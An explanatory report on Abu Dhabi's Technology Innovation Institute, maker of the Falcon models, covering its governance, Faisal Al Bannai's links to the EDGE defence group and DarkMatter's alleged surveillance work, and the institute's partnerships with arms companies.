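# The Technology Innovation Institute's ties to the UAE defence and security sector, and the scrutiny of them

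## What is the Technology Innovation Institute, and who runs it?

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is an applied research laboratory in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Abu Dhabi government funds it and oversees it through a parent body, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). Outside the Gulf, people know TII mainly for Falcon, a family of large language models that anyone can download and run. Faisal Al Bannai, who has run ATRC since its founding in 2020, also chairs EDGE, the UAE's state-owned defence group. Before he took either post, he founded DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company that worked as a contractor on a state surveillance programme, according to a 2019 Reuters report.

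One official oversees the laboratory and chairs the national arms group. This is a personal tie, which becomes an institutional one if money, staff or projects pass between the two organisations. It matters to someone who uses Falcon only if it changes the models or how people reach them. Public documents are clearest on which posts he holds and who appointed him.

### The chain of control

Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the emirate's government, is at the top of the hierarchy. On 20 May 2020 Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then the ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued the law that created ATRC, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2020). Under that law ATRC has its own legal personality but answers to the Executive Council. ATRC's board approves its strategy, annual budget and organisational structure, which the Executive Council must then also approve. ATRC must report to the Executive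 Council every three months on its work and finances. The Executive Council can also change ATRC's functions or move it under another body.

The chairman of the Executive Council appoints the board and, by a separate resolution, the secretary general, who runs ATRC from day to day. In May 2020 that chairman was Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and now president of the UAE. On the day the law came out, he signed one resolution appointing a five-member board headed by his son, Sheikh Khaled, and another making Al Bannai secretary general, a post that carries a seat on the board. Board members serve renewable three-year terms, so the 2020 resolution does not show who is on the board now.

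As secretary general, Al Bannai has a board above him and a cabinet above the board. On paper, he does not own the laboratory or control its budget. But he drafts the strategy, budget and organisational structure that the others approve, follows the programmes through, and hires outside experts on terms he sets. This gives him a great deal of say over what gets researched.

The law does not mention TII, but it allows ATRC to set up companies and laboratories. Its definition of "advanced technology" lists artificial intelligence, robotics, aerospace, food and pharmaceuticals, among other fields. Defence is not listed, but the list is open-ended and could still cover it. TII's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global center for advanced technology research* (2020) announced the institute about six months later as ATRC's "dedicated applied research pillar". TII began with seven centres, for quantum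 research, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems. In 2021 it added the AI centre that went on to build Falcon, according to Middle East AI News' *Can UAE-built Falcon rival global AI models?*

It is less clear who picks TII's chief executive. The best public evidence is TII's 2021 announcement of its first chief executive, *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints Eminent Technologist Dr Ray O. Johnson as CEO*. In it, Al Bannai welcomed Johnson on behalf of ATRC and explained what "we" had wanted in "the person entrusted with this role". This wording suggests that Al Bannai had a hand in the choice, but it does not show that the decision was his. The current chief executive is Najwa Aaraj, herself a former DarkMatter executive.

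Besides TII, ATRC has two other arms, ASPIRE, which manages research programmes, and VentureOne, which commercialises the results. Thomas described how a typical project moves between them in *Man on a Mission*, an admiring profile of Al Bannai that the magazine Inc. Arabia ran in October 2024. ASPIRE's staff approach possible clients in six priority sectors, one of which is "safety and security", and look for a problem that new technology might solve. They take the problem to TII, which by then had 1,200 researchers in ten centres, and the researchers propose a solution with a timetable and a budget. If the client approves the proposal, ASPIRE pays for the research and represents the client while the work goes on. Once TII has something that works, VentureOne either licenses it to a company or builds a start-up around it. Thomas noted that the original client may well become the first customer.

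In November 2023 VentureOne launched one such start-up, AI71, a sister company of TII. AI71 sells specialised products built on the general Falcon models that TII gives away. These products include a healthcare tool and an automated call-centre agent.

Most of the money comes from the government, as far as outsiders can tell. The 2020 law lists annual government appropriations first among ATRC's resources, followed by returns on its investments, grants and donations, and outside support for particular pieces of research. TII's launch announcement promised "committed long-term funding". ATRC's membership entry at EARTO, a European association of research organisations, gives 2024 figures of 1,417 employees, 68 patent applications and four spin-off companies, but lists income as "N/A". The lack of financial detail matters because ASPIRE funds work on behalf of clients, so a breakdown of spending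 by client would do much to show how much of TII's research serves defence and security customers and how much serves hospitals and farms.

The law gives the arms group EDGE no authority over ATRC, and ATRC's *About VentureOne* names only ATRC as overseeing TII's research centres. In terms of formal control, Al Bannai himself is the link between TII and EDGE.

### Al Bannai's posts

He came to government from business. He founded Axiom Telecom, a mobile-phone distributor, in 1997 and DarkMatter in 2014 (2015 in some accounts). By Thomas's figures, Axiom grew into a US$2.5 billion company and DarkMatter into a $400 million one.

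The state assembled EDGE and appointed Al Bannai its first managing director and chief executive, so he was not its founder, although writers often credit him with founding it as well as the other two companies. Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince and deputy supreme commander of the armed forces, inaugurated the group on 5 November 2019. According to EDGE (2019), its first phase merged more than 25 entities from Emirates Defence Industries Company, Emirates Advanced Investments Group and Tawazun Holding. *At the Cutting EDGE*, Verma's report in the defence press, described the new group as government owned. Gulf Business set the merger within a wider effort by Abu Dhabi to consolidate its companies as it adjusted to lower oil prices. Janes (2019), the defence publisher, reported that the group had revenue of more than $5 billion. Al Bannai told the press that its aims were to give the UAE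 sovereignty in defence and to export advanced technology.

Al Bannai had been EDGE's chief executive for about six months when he was appointed to ATRC. EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020) identified him as "EDGE MD and CEO", so the two roles have overlapped since ATRC's first week. For about twenty months, from May 2020 to January 2022, he was chief executive of the arms group and also ran the research council day to day. During that time ATRC set up TII, opened its first centres and hired its first chief executive. If the two organisations influenced each other through him, they most likely did so in this period.

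At the end of January 2022 Mansour AlMulla took over as EDGE's managing director and chief executive, and Al Bannai became executive chairman, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's Edge appoints Faisal Al Bannai as executive chairman of board* (2022) reported. The company's announcement, carried in Zawya's *Mansour Mohamed AlMulla announced as new Group MD and CEO*, described Al Bannai as still "at the helm". EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai*, an official biography from July 2025, lists him as chairman of the board, without the word "executive". He may now have a smaller part in running the company, or the title may just have been shortened.

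The same biography says Al Bannai was appointed adviser to the UAE president for strategic research and advanced technology in April 2024, with the rank of minister. The president, Mohamed bin Zayed, had earlier inaugurated EDGE and signed Al Bannai's appointment to ATRC. The biography also lists seats on the Emirates Research and Development Council, a council for autonomous systems, and the board of trustees of Khalifa University. Al Bannai seems better described as a trusted official whom one ruler has put in charge of several parts of the country's technology policy, including weapons, than as an arms executive who also runs a laboratory. The overlap between his defence and research posts therefore looks deliberate.

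EDGE's biography of him leaves out DarkMatter. It includes Axiom Telecom and a lifetime achievement award from 2005, so lack of space is unlikely to be the reason. But the connection is public. UAE University's biography named him as DarkMatter's founder, Gulf Business did so on EDGE's launch, and Thomas presented the company as one of his successes. The omission suggests little more than that EDGE would rather not advertise the link.

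### Falcon

TII announced Falcon in March 2023, the same week OpenAI announced GPT-4. The first model had 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It came from a unit in TII's AI centre that had earlier built NOOR, an Arabic model. Middle East AI News reported that training took 75 percent of the computing power OpenAI had used for GPT-3. TII attributed this to careful selection of the training text. Two months after the announcement, TII released the model, Falcon 40B, for research and commercial use. For the next two months it topped the ranking of open models kept by Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them.

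TII describes Falcon as open source, but "open-weight" is the safer term. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code. By contrast, another Abu Dhabi laboratory, the Institute of Foundation Models, released six models together with their training data and code in September 2026, as Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

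The distinction matters to someone uneasy about who made a model. A person with the weights can run the model on their own computer, offline if they like, so that nothing they type reaches TII. The developer cannot take back their copy or secretly alter it. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, and without the full training data an outsider has no direct way to check what the developer taught the model.

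Al Bannai told Thomas that the government pays for models and gives them away because AI "should not be controlled by the few", and many people should work together on a common base. He added that companies could then specialise the base for medicine or law and keep those versions proprietary. Aaraj gave a more national reason in Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, saying the Falcon results show that the UAE is "not just a consumer of frontier technologies". She also argued that open release brings transparency and collaboration. Both officials are describing their own motives, in terms that flatter them. The commercial part of Al Bannai's account fits later events, since AI71 appeared six months after the first free release and sells the kind of product he described. A free model is also good advertising for a young institute that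 needs to recruit researchers from abroad, which Al Bannai listed among ATRC's main objectives.

By late 2026 the Falcon family had moved towards small models and Arabic. Falcon H1R 7B is a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, and Falcon-H1 Arabic led a public ranking of open Arabic models. The newest release, in the first week of October 2026, had three parts, according to *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM in Al Bayan. Falcon-Emirati, a seven-billion-parameter model built on Falcon-H1 Arabic, handles the Emirati dialect. It scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a test of the dialect's everyday speech, idioms and poetry, ahead of every other open model in the comparison. Falcon ASR turns speech into text in Arabic and four European languages. Falcon OCR Arabic extracts text from images and documents.

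Al Bannai and Aaraj both spoke at that launch, he as secretary general of ATRC and she as TII's chief executive, so the line of control was still in place that month. Their emphasis had shifted somewhat from 2024. Aaraj talked about "sovereign" AI, and Al Bannai said that having such capabilities inside the UAE let the country set its own priorities. Al Bayan also reported that users would reach Falcon-Emirati through Falcon Chat, an online service. Text typed into a chat service goes to the operator's servers, whereas people who download a model can run it on their own computers. Open weights therefore don't protect the text of people who use the chat service, and who runs the operator matters much more to them.

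### TII is not G42

Readers often confuse TII with G42, an Abu Dhabi company that also has a large role in AI and close ties to the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. G42 does not make Falcon, which is TII's model. Other Abu Dhabi organisations also develop Arabic models. The university MBZUAI and the company Inception42 developed Jais 3, which *Talking your language* (Arafa, October 2026) covers.

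TII and G42 cooperate. In 2026 Core42, a G42 company, signed an agreement with TII to develop cybersecurity and "digital sovereignty" technology, according to Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security*. Leaders of both organisations also sit on the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which the ruler of Abu Dhabi created in January 2024 to develop the emirate's AI policy and investment strategy. Zawya's *New council to develop and implement AI policies in Abu Dhabi* listed Sheikh Tahnoun, who is responsible for national security, as chairman, Sheikh Khaled as vice-chairman, and both Al Bannai and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, among the members. But TII reports to ATRC, while G42 has its own chairman and management, so an allegation about G42's investors, customers or foreign partners needs separate evidence before it counts against TII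 or Falcon.

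## What was DarkMatter accused of, and what is known of Al Bannai's part?

DarkMatter presented itself as a cybersecurity company, but journalists reported that some of its staff also hacked activists, journalists and foreign leaders for the UAE government. The evidence that people who worked for DarkMatter hacked illegally is strong, because three of them admitted breaking American computer-crime law in a settlement with US prosecutors. The evidence about Al Bannai himself is much weaker. He founded and owned the company, and ran it when the work reportedly began, but little public evidence shows what he knew about the people it targeted.

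### A defensive company with one main customer

DarkMatter launched publicly in November 2015 at a conference in Dubai, where Al Bannai, its chief executive, gave a keynote speech. The Intercept's October 2016 investigation *Spies for Hire* described the launch. DarkMatter offered network defence, secure communications and sweeps for hidden bugs, and called itself a "digital defense and intelligence service" for the UAE.

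Kevin Healy, DarkMatter's director of communications, told The Intercept that the company was privately held and received no funding from the UAE. But the Arabian Business article *Faisal Al Bannai* reported, when sales doubled to $400 million, that about 80 percent of DarkMatter's revenue came from UAE government contracts. Both statements can be true, since the government could be a customer without being an investor. Still, a company that depends so heavily on one customer can't easily refuse its requests. DarkMatter's offices were two floors away from the National Electronic Security Authority (NESA), the UAE's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, and its senior vice-president for technology research had held the same job at NESA.

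By late 2016 the company had more than 400 staff. Some came from Google, Samsung and Qualcomm, and others from the American security services. One had analysed foreign networks for the US Defense Department, another had been a Pentagon counterintelligence agent, and a third had been a senior technical adviser to the NSA. Some job offers reached half a million dollars a year.

Many of DarkMatter's recruits came from CyberPoint, a Baltimore company that had a contract with the UAE's interior ministry. One former employee believed that CyberPoint could not or would not do certain offensive work, and that "the client did not want to be told no". DarkMatter seems not to have been a subsidiary of CyberPoint, although some later accounts call it one. Karl Gumtow, CyberPoint's chief executive, told The Intercept that nobody had bought any part of his company and that it had never contracted with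 DarkMatter.

More than five sources, most of them anonymous, told The Intercept that DarkMatter or a subsidiary was hiring hackers for "offensive" work, meaning breaking into other people's devices. The main named source, Italian security researcher Simone Margaritelli, said an interviewer had described a plan for surveillance across the UAE's main cities for the government. Healy replied that nobody from DarkMatter had ever interviewed Margaritelli and that the interviewer was only an outside consultant, though several sources said he was an employee with a company email address. Healy also said that DarkMatter did not "own or develop any cybersecurity solutions for offensive purposes".

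A careful reader might have suspended judgement on the basis of this article alone. Several of its sources thought that DarkMatter hid its offensive projects from the staff who did defensive work. Some former employees now work at TII, and having worked at DarkMatter does not by itself show that they took part in hacking or knew about it.

### Project Raven

Reuters published a more detailed account on 30 January 2019, describing Project Raven, a secret UAE programme that used former American intelligence staff to spy on other governments, militants and human rights activists. Rescorla (2020) quoted several passages from the account in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*, a ruling on a dispute at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to those passages, the Emiratis moved the programme from an American contractor to DarkMatter in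 2016. Lori Stroud, a former NSA employee who worked on the programme for three years, and other Americans said they later saw it target fellow Americans.

Besides conducting interviews, Reuters reviewed programme documents, which showed that by June 2017 the team had gained access to the mobile device of Nadia Mansoor. Her husband, the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, received a ten-year prison sentence after a secret trial. Secondary accounts of the Reuters reporting also list the emir of Qatar, the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman and the British journalist Rori Donaghy among the targets.

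The programme was older than DarkMatter. According to secondary accounts of a further Reuters investigation, from December 2019, it began in 2008 as a unit that American consultants helped to set up within Mohamed bin Zayed's court. If so, DarkMatter took over work that already belonged to the state. Mohamed bin Zayed later inaugurated EDGE and appointed Al Bannai to ATRC, so it seems unlikely that he held DarkMatter's part in the programme against Al Bannai.

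Daniel Wolford, another former DarkMatter employee, disputed the story. "We did not hack Americans," he told the technology site Ars Technica two days after it appeared, according to secondary accounts. He said the team's job was to help the UAE build a national cybersecurity programme, and that it had drawn up a target list as an exercise to teach the Emiratis about "lawful targeting and collection".

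Wolford had worked there, so his denial deserves some weight, but he rejected the claim about Americans and did not deny all hacking. A training exercise might explain a list of names, but it doesn't explain documents about access to Nadia Mansoor's device. The word "lawful" doesn't settle much either, since UAE law might well permit surveillance of activists and their families.

### Why Mozilla and Google turned the company away

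Browser makers were among the first to act on the Reuters report. In December 2017 DarkMatter had asked Mozilla to accept it as a certificate authority, a body that vouches for the identity of websites. When someone opens a secure website, the browser checks the site's digital certificate and accepts it if the issuer is on a built-in list of authorities. A dishonest authority on that list could therefore certify an impostor's copy of a bank or an email service. The browser would give no warning, and whoever ran the copy could read what people typed into it.

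The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in 2019 that DarkMatter should not have this power because it had "a business interest in subverting encryption". DarkMatter had a good technical case. It had passed two outside audits, and it said Mozilla had successfully completed policy and technical reviews by January 2019.

Mozilla opened a public discussion the next month, after the Reuters report. On 9 July 2019 Wayne Thayer, who managed its certificate policy, recommended refusing the application and withdrawing trust from six lesser certificates that DarkMatter already held, and a colleague agreed. In August, Google blocked websites with DarkMatter's certificates in its Chrome and Android browsers, according to secondary accounts of a Reuters report.

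Mozilla had not caught DarkMatter issuing a false certificate. Its staff wrote that they were "not aware of direct evidence of misused certificates", but they thought future misuse was likely because of journalists' reports of spying by the company.

DarkMatter's certificate business, by then renamed Digital Trust, appealed. In the *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019), the company's general counsel alleged bias, discrimination and undisclosed conflicts of interest. He argued that Mozilla got more than 90 percent of its revenue from search-engine companies, some of which had an interest in the certificate market. The company also argued that the law treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders, so Mozilla should not hold one firm's alleged conduct against another.

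Mozilla's technical leadership committee rejected the appeal in February 2020. Rescorla, writing for the committee, called the link between Google's commercial interests and a Mozilla employee's judgement "tenuous at best". The committee considered whether Thayer had acted reasonably, and found it reasonable to take reports from reputable news organisations seriously. It did not investigate the hacking itself, so its ruling adds no independent evidence about Project Raven.

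The dispute revealed who owned DarkMatter. The company had told Mozilla that "Al Bannai is the sole beneficial shareholder of the DarkMatter Group", and later confirmed that he also controlled Digital Trust. Thayer concluded that moving the certificate business into a separate company would give users little protection if the same man owned both. Mozilla did leave Digital Trust a smaller role, allowing it to issue certificates under an established authority that checked the websites and kept the secret keys. This seems a fair compromise, because it let people in the UAE obtain certificates locally without asking Firefox users to rely on DarkMatter's good faith.

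### The American settlement, the lawsuit and the call for sanctions

By early 2021 much of DarkMatter's business had moved to Digital14. According to secondary accounts, the trade publication Intelligence Online reported that January that Digital14 had taken over DarkMatter's main activities, including its laboratory for finding software flaws. Digital14 also distributed Katim, DarkMatter's secure communications system. But DarkMatter remained a legal entity, and its former staff remained accountable for their earlier work.

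In September 2021 three of them reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the defendants keep to the terms. Marc Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Ryan Adams $600,000 and Daniel Gericke $335,000. They also agreed to help investigators, give up their security clearances and accept limits on future work. The three admitted violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and restrictions on the sale of sensitive military technology, according to *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*, by the Center for Justice and Accountability, a legal group that represents one of the alleged victims. In August 2022 a separate settlement with the State Department barred the men for three years from activities covered by US arms-export rules.

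The three defendants' formal admissions about their own conduct are the firmest evidence in the affair. A settlement alone would be weaker evidence, because defendants sometimes settle to avoid the risk of a trial. The agreement covered the three as individuals and did not bind DarkMatter.

In December 2021 the Saudi women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for the right to drive, sued the company and the same three men in a federal court in Oregon. Her lawyers allege that the defendants hacked her iPhone and gave the UAE's security services access to her location, contacts and messages. In March 2018 security officers detained her in Abu Dhabi, where she was studying, and put her on a plane to Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials imprisoned and tortured her there, according to CJA. She has since left prison but remains under a travel ban.

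The main question in the case has been whether an American court can hear it. Judge Karin Immergut dismissed it in March 2023 but allowed al-Hathloul to file again, which she did that May. In the summer of 2025 the judge let the computer-fraud claims go ahead but dismissed separate claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain grave abuses. EFF, which also represents al-Hathloul, said no human rights case of this kind had got so far under the computer-fraud law before. *US judge revives Saudi activist’s hacking lawsuit against UAE-based DarkMatter Group* (Dinzeo, 2025) reports that the judge relied on a recent appeals ruling that had widened US courts' reach over foreign defendants in internet cases. She decided that the alleged acts were connected closely enough to the United States, but did not decide whether they had happened.

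In DarkMatter Group's *Defendants’ Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal and Stay Pending Appeal* (2025), the four defendants asked to appeal that ruling immediately and to pause the case until the appeal was decided. Al-Hathloul opposed the request in September, according to EFF's *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter* (2025). CJA lists the case as active, and EFF's *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022) also presents it as current.

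DarkMatter gave its fullest reply in October 2025, in its formal answer to the lawsuit (DarkMatter Group, 2025). It denied hacking al-Hathloul and denied nearly everything in the complaint about Project Raven continuing under its management. It admitted that Baier, Adams and Gericke had become its employees, and said Baier had held supervisory positions from about January 2016 until about November 2019. It said that, as a contractor, it had "seconded employees to the UAE government", and that it knew nothing of any government operation involving al-Hathloul.

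This is a weaker position than Healy's 2016 claim that DarkMatter did no offensive work. The 2025 answer leaves open the possibility that staff on DarkMatter's payroll hacked people under government orders, so long as the company had no part in operations against al-Hathloul. The company's lawyers also argued that DarkMatter had immunity because it had acted as an agent of the UAE. This argument does not concede the accusations, since defendants may plead several defences at once, but it makes it hard to describe DarkMatter as a private firm that merely had the government as a customer.

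A few days after al-Hathloul sued, 18 members of the US Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Adam Schiff, sent a letter urging the Treasury and State Departments to sanction DarkMatter, three other surveillance companies and their senior executives. They accused the companies of enabling human rights abuses.

### What connects Al Bannai himself

Al Bannai was DarkMatter's chief executive in 2016, when, according to Reuters, Project Raven was transferred to the company. Baier took up his first supervisory post there the same year. In 2019 Al Bannai was the company's sole beneficial owner, so he had the final say and the profits were his.

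What Al Bannai knew is much less clear. The Intercept's sources said in 2016 that "top leadership" took part in interviews for offensive jobs and knew what the jobs involved, but The Intercept did not say that this included him. According to secondary accounts, The Intercept also reported in 2019 that DarkMatter's chief financial officer had moved some American staff to a new company after the 2016 article appeared. That suggests senior managers took the exposure seriously, but it does not show what Al Bannai, the owner, knew.

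Al Bannai probably knew that his company supplied people for government surveillance, since most of its business came from government contracts. This doesn't show that he knew whom they targeted. If DarkMatter lent staff to the state, as it now says, officials may have chosen the targets without telling him.

Al Bannai's own public remarks reveal little about his part. In 2018 he reportedly confirmed that DarkMatter worked very closely with the UAE government. The company later told Mozilla that its chief executive had publicly rejected the "baseless and defamatory allegations", but Karim Sabbagh may have been chief executive by then, so the denial may not have been Al Bannai's. In November 2019, two weeks after EDGE's launch, Al Bannai told Warner, in *Abu Dhabi defence group Edge looks to smart technology to tackle low-tech*, that DarkMatter had taught him that "there's always a way to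 develop at speed" and at reasonable cost, and that he wanted to bring that approach to the arms group. Ten months after the Reuters report, he was still presenting DarkMatter as an example to follow, though he was talking about engineering and not defending Project Raven.

No charge, sanction or court finding against Al Bannai appears in EFF's and CJA's accounts of the lawsuit, in Mozilla's ruling or in DarkMatter's answer. Al-Hathloul's lawyers would have had good reason to mention one, so its absence is some evidence that none exists, but not proof. The lawmakers' request came closest to targeting him because it covered senior executives, but secondary accounts of it do not name him. If the Oregon case reaches the stage at which each side must hand over documents, DarkMatter's contracts and internal messages may show who approved the secondments and what they knew about the work.

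## How closely does the institute work with the defence industry?

TII works closely with the defence industry, and the connection goes beyond Al Bannai's two posts. One senior scientist has worked for DarkMatter, TII and EDGE. TII has signed agreements with French and Emirati arms companies, and start-ups built on TII's research offer software for drone swarms and military intelligence. EDGE has built Falcon into an intelligence system. Nearly all of this information comes from the organisations' own announcements, which are good evidence that a partnership exists but much weaker evidence of how far it has progressed.

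### People who came from DarkMatter

Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive since May 2024, has a doctorate in applied cryptography from Princeton. Her official biography, TII's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj*, says that before joining TII she was senior vice president of products and cryptography development at DarkMatter. An undated notice in EC MEA also lists her as senior vice president for special projects there. That unit came under the office of the chief executive, then Al Bannai. Her duties included assessing the design of secure products, setting up authentication and encryption projects, and overseeing DarkMatter's test laboratories.

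These are ordinary duties at a firm that sells secure communications, though "special projects" may sound suspicious given DarkMatter's record. Neither the biography nor the notice connects Aaraj with Project Raven. Her job at DarkMatter isn't evidence that she was involved, but the omission doesn't rule it out, since such documents would be unlikely to mention it.

By her account, she and Al Bannai were already thinking about something like TII at DarkMatter before the government created it. Inc. Arabia's *Rooted In Resolve* (2025), a friendly profile, recounts that she met him while advising a UAE government body as a consultant, and became one of DarkMatter's first employees. While there, she recalls, "much before TII came into being", the two discussed the need for a national research organisation whose technology would be sovereign, strategic and commercially useful. She then helped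 set up TII, and led its cryptography and robotics centres before becoming chief executive.

Aaraj's biography lists a seat on the board of Abu Dhabi Ship Building, a naval shipbuilder in the EDGE defence group.

Chaouki Kasmi has moved between the organisations more often. A specialist in electromagnetic interference, he came to the UAE from France's national cybersecurity agency. He ran DarkMatter's mobile and telecommunications laboratory, then TII's directed-energy centre, and then became TII's chief innovation officer, according to TII's *Dr. Chaouki Kasmi*. He held that post in December 2024, when Inc. Arabia's *The GCC's Tech Vanguard* featured him. A month later he was EDGE's president of technology and innovation, in charge of its new centres for electro-optics and for radar and electronic warfare, according to EDGE Group's *Dr. Chaouki Kasmi* (2025). EDGE Group still listed him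 in that job in July 2025. By November he was TII's chief innovation officer again.

Kasmi's moves are the clearest sign that the tie extends beyond Al Bannai. In less than a year he went from a senior post at TII to the arms group EDGE, ran research there in fields close to his old ones, and returned to TII with the same title. It is unclear from the biographies whether EDGE borrowed him or hired him. EDGE's versions of his biography call DarkMatter only "a prominent cybersecurity firm", whereas TII names the company in both his biography and Aaraj's. TII gave these two former DarkMatter managers some of its most senior jobs, but their careers don't show that it absorbed a DarkMatter department.

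### Research with military uses

Of TII's nine research centres, the one for directed energy has the most obvious military side. Directed energy means concentrating electromagnetic waves, laser light or sound on something at a distance. The centre's brochure, *The energy behind innovation* (2023), lists defence among the uses of its high-power lasers, alongside industry, communication and space. Specific applications range from lightning protection and landmine clearance to "laser countermeasure", which usually means using a laser to blind or confuse a sensor. Another department lists "Stealth/Radar" as a research field, and a third works on sonar. The brochure also mentions technologies already "delivered to our clients", but doesn't name the clients.

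Much of this physics has both civilian and military uses. A laser that stays focused over several kilometres can carry data to a satellite or damage a drone, and the early research for either use may look much the same. The purpose of the work is therefore easier to judge from the customer and the finished product than from the name of the centre.

In May 2025 TII announced software that lets a group of drones divide a task among themselves without central command. TII presented it in *Abu Dhabi’s Technology Innovation Institute Advances Swarm of Drone Technology* (2025) as a tool for disaster response, crop monitoring and ecosystem restoration. VentureOne, ATRC's commercial arm, was preparing to sell it to sectors including law enforcement and energy. The announcement did not mention the armed forces. Eight months later SIRBAI, a new company with a former TII robotics director as its technology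 chief, launched a drone-swarm product for military use.

TII's secure-systems and propulsion centres could also do military work, since armed forces need protected communications and engines. But none of the agreements described below lists secure communications or propulsion as a subject.

### Agreements with arms companies

TII's partnerships with French companies are mostly plans for joint research. At the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, it signed an agreement with Thales, the French defence and aerospace group, that set up a long-term framework for joint research in three fields, according to Thales (2025). The first is quantum sensing, which uses quantum physics to measure gravity and magnetic fields very precisely and can help with navigation. The second is autonomous vehicles, including swarms and their command systems. The third is high-energy lasers and compact power sources for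 "future power beaming and defence applications". Both organisations will contribute researchers, but the announcement includes no product, price or delivery date and does not show that TII has supplied any defence technology.

At the same show, TII and Safran.AI, part of another French defence group, announced plans to form an alliance and signed a collaboration agreement to begin work. Safran.AI brings experience in analysing satellite images for military customers, while TII brings software that coordinates several AI tools. ASDNews' *Safran and the Technology Innovation Institute Intend to Lead the Next Evolution* (2025) describes the planned result as a system that turns images into intelligence and "recommended courses of action". Analysts would question it in ordinary language through a language model trained specifically for military use. The announcement does not identify that model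 as Falcon. The partners planned a single team with members in both France and the UAE, a closer arrangement than the one with Thales.

In January 2026 TII made a more specific agreement with Resource Industries, an Abu Dhabi defence company, at UMEX, the city's exhibition of unmanned vehicles. TII will supply the company's aircraft with synthetic aperture radar, which uses radar echoes to build detailed images even at night or through cloud, and with a radio-frequency and magnetic mapping system that helps them navigate when an enemy jams GPS. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute and Resource Industries Partner to Advance Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the uses as "modern airpower and intelligence gathering". The agreement goes beyond a promise of joint research because it specifies equipment for the aircraft. But the announcement gives no value or number of aircraft, so the agreement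 could cover anything from a trial to a large order.

SIRBAI's agreement with EDGE, also made at UMEX, reveals the most about how the organisations are connected. Aaraj signed it as TII's chief executive, although the partner was SIRBAI, and Khaled Al Zaabi signed for EDGE. EDR Magazine's *SIRBAI Partners with EDGE to advance AI-Powered swarming capabilities* (2026) reports that Al Bannai was present. The announcement introduced him as EDGE's chairman and an adviser to the UAE president, but did not mention that he also runs ATRC, which gave him a senior post on each side of the deal.

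SIRBAI would supply software that plans missions and coordinates groups of drones, and EDGE would supply the drones, ranging from models a soldier can carry to large combat aircraft. The listed missions include search and rescue, convoy protection and attacks on enemy air defences. The software would also help recognise targets and assess threats.

It is less clear how firm the deal is. The two companies agreed "to explore" working together and the "potential deployment" of the software, but later in the same announcement SIRBAI's technology "will be integrated" across EDGE's drones. The cautious wording seems more reliable because it describes the agreement itself. However, EDGE had already tested the software in a series of demonstrations, so the project was more than an idea.

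According to the announcement, EDGE chose SIRBAI for the quality of its technology. That may well be true, but outsiders have little means of checking it. Al Bannai holds a senior post on both sides, so an independent evaluation or a competition with other suppliers would make the claim much easier to believe, but the announcement mentions neither.

The third January agreement has the least to do with combat, but it is the one that names both TII and EDGE as parties. They agreed with SteerAI, a maker of self-driving technology, and Micropolis, a robotics manufacturer, to pilot driverless vehicles that carry goods within and between factories. According to the announcement in Zawya (2026), Micropolis supplies the vehicles, SteerAI supplies the software that directs the fleet, TII supplies an AI system that combines sensor data and flags problems, and EDGE brings the parts together. The immediate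 use is industrial logistics, but an EDGE executive said the group wanted to bring new technology into the UAE's "industrial defence hub", so the work could make EDGE a more efficient arms manufacturer.

SteerAI had made a more directly military agreement a year earlier. In February 2025 it agreed to fit its self-driving equipment to 20 THeMIS ground robots made by Milrem Robotics, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *SteerAI Autonomous System Powers UGVs for UAE Land Forces Integration Programme* (2025). The robots were for a programme to evaluate unmanned vehicles and bring them into the UAE's land forces. Of all these agreements, this one describes a military order most clearly, because it specifies the equipment, the number of vehicles and the force that will use them.

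The announcements do not show how much of TII's work is for defence. Companies like to publicise military partnerships at arms fairs, which could make such work look more important than it is. Secret projects, however, would not appear in press releases. TII also does plenty of civilian research. In September 2025, for example, it presented a fibre laser for medicine manufacturing and materials processing, and opened a robotics and AI hub with the chipmaker Nvidia.

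### Who owns SteerAI and SIRBAI?

VentureOne founded SteerAI, and TII developed its technology, according to the company description in Zawya. Since VentureOne belongs to ATRC, SteerAI began as a government company. It launched in November 2024. *SteerAI*, an article in the UAE military magazine Al Jundi, lists direct combat, medical evacuation and resupply among the missions the company's products can perform. None of these accounts lists SteerAI's shareholders, so outside investors may have bought in since.

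SIRBAI's owner is harder to establish. Its technology chief, Dario Albani, was a senior director of robotics at TII in May 2025, when TII was presenting its swarm software for civilian uses. At SIRBAI's launch, he called it "a defence company" that aimed to move swarm research from the laboratory into the field. Alzaabi (2026) reported in *SIRBAI launches Middle East's first AI drone swarm platform at UMEX 2026* that many of SIRBAI's staff had worked at TII and that its core AI models built on TII's research. SIRBAI had more than 40 engineers.

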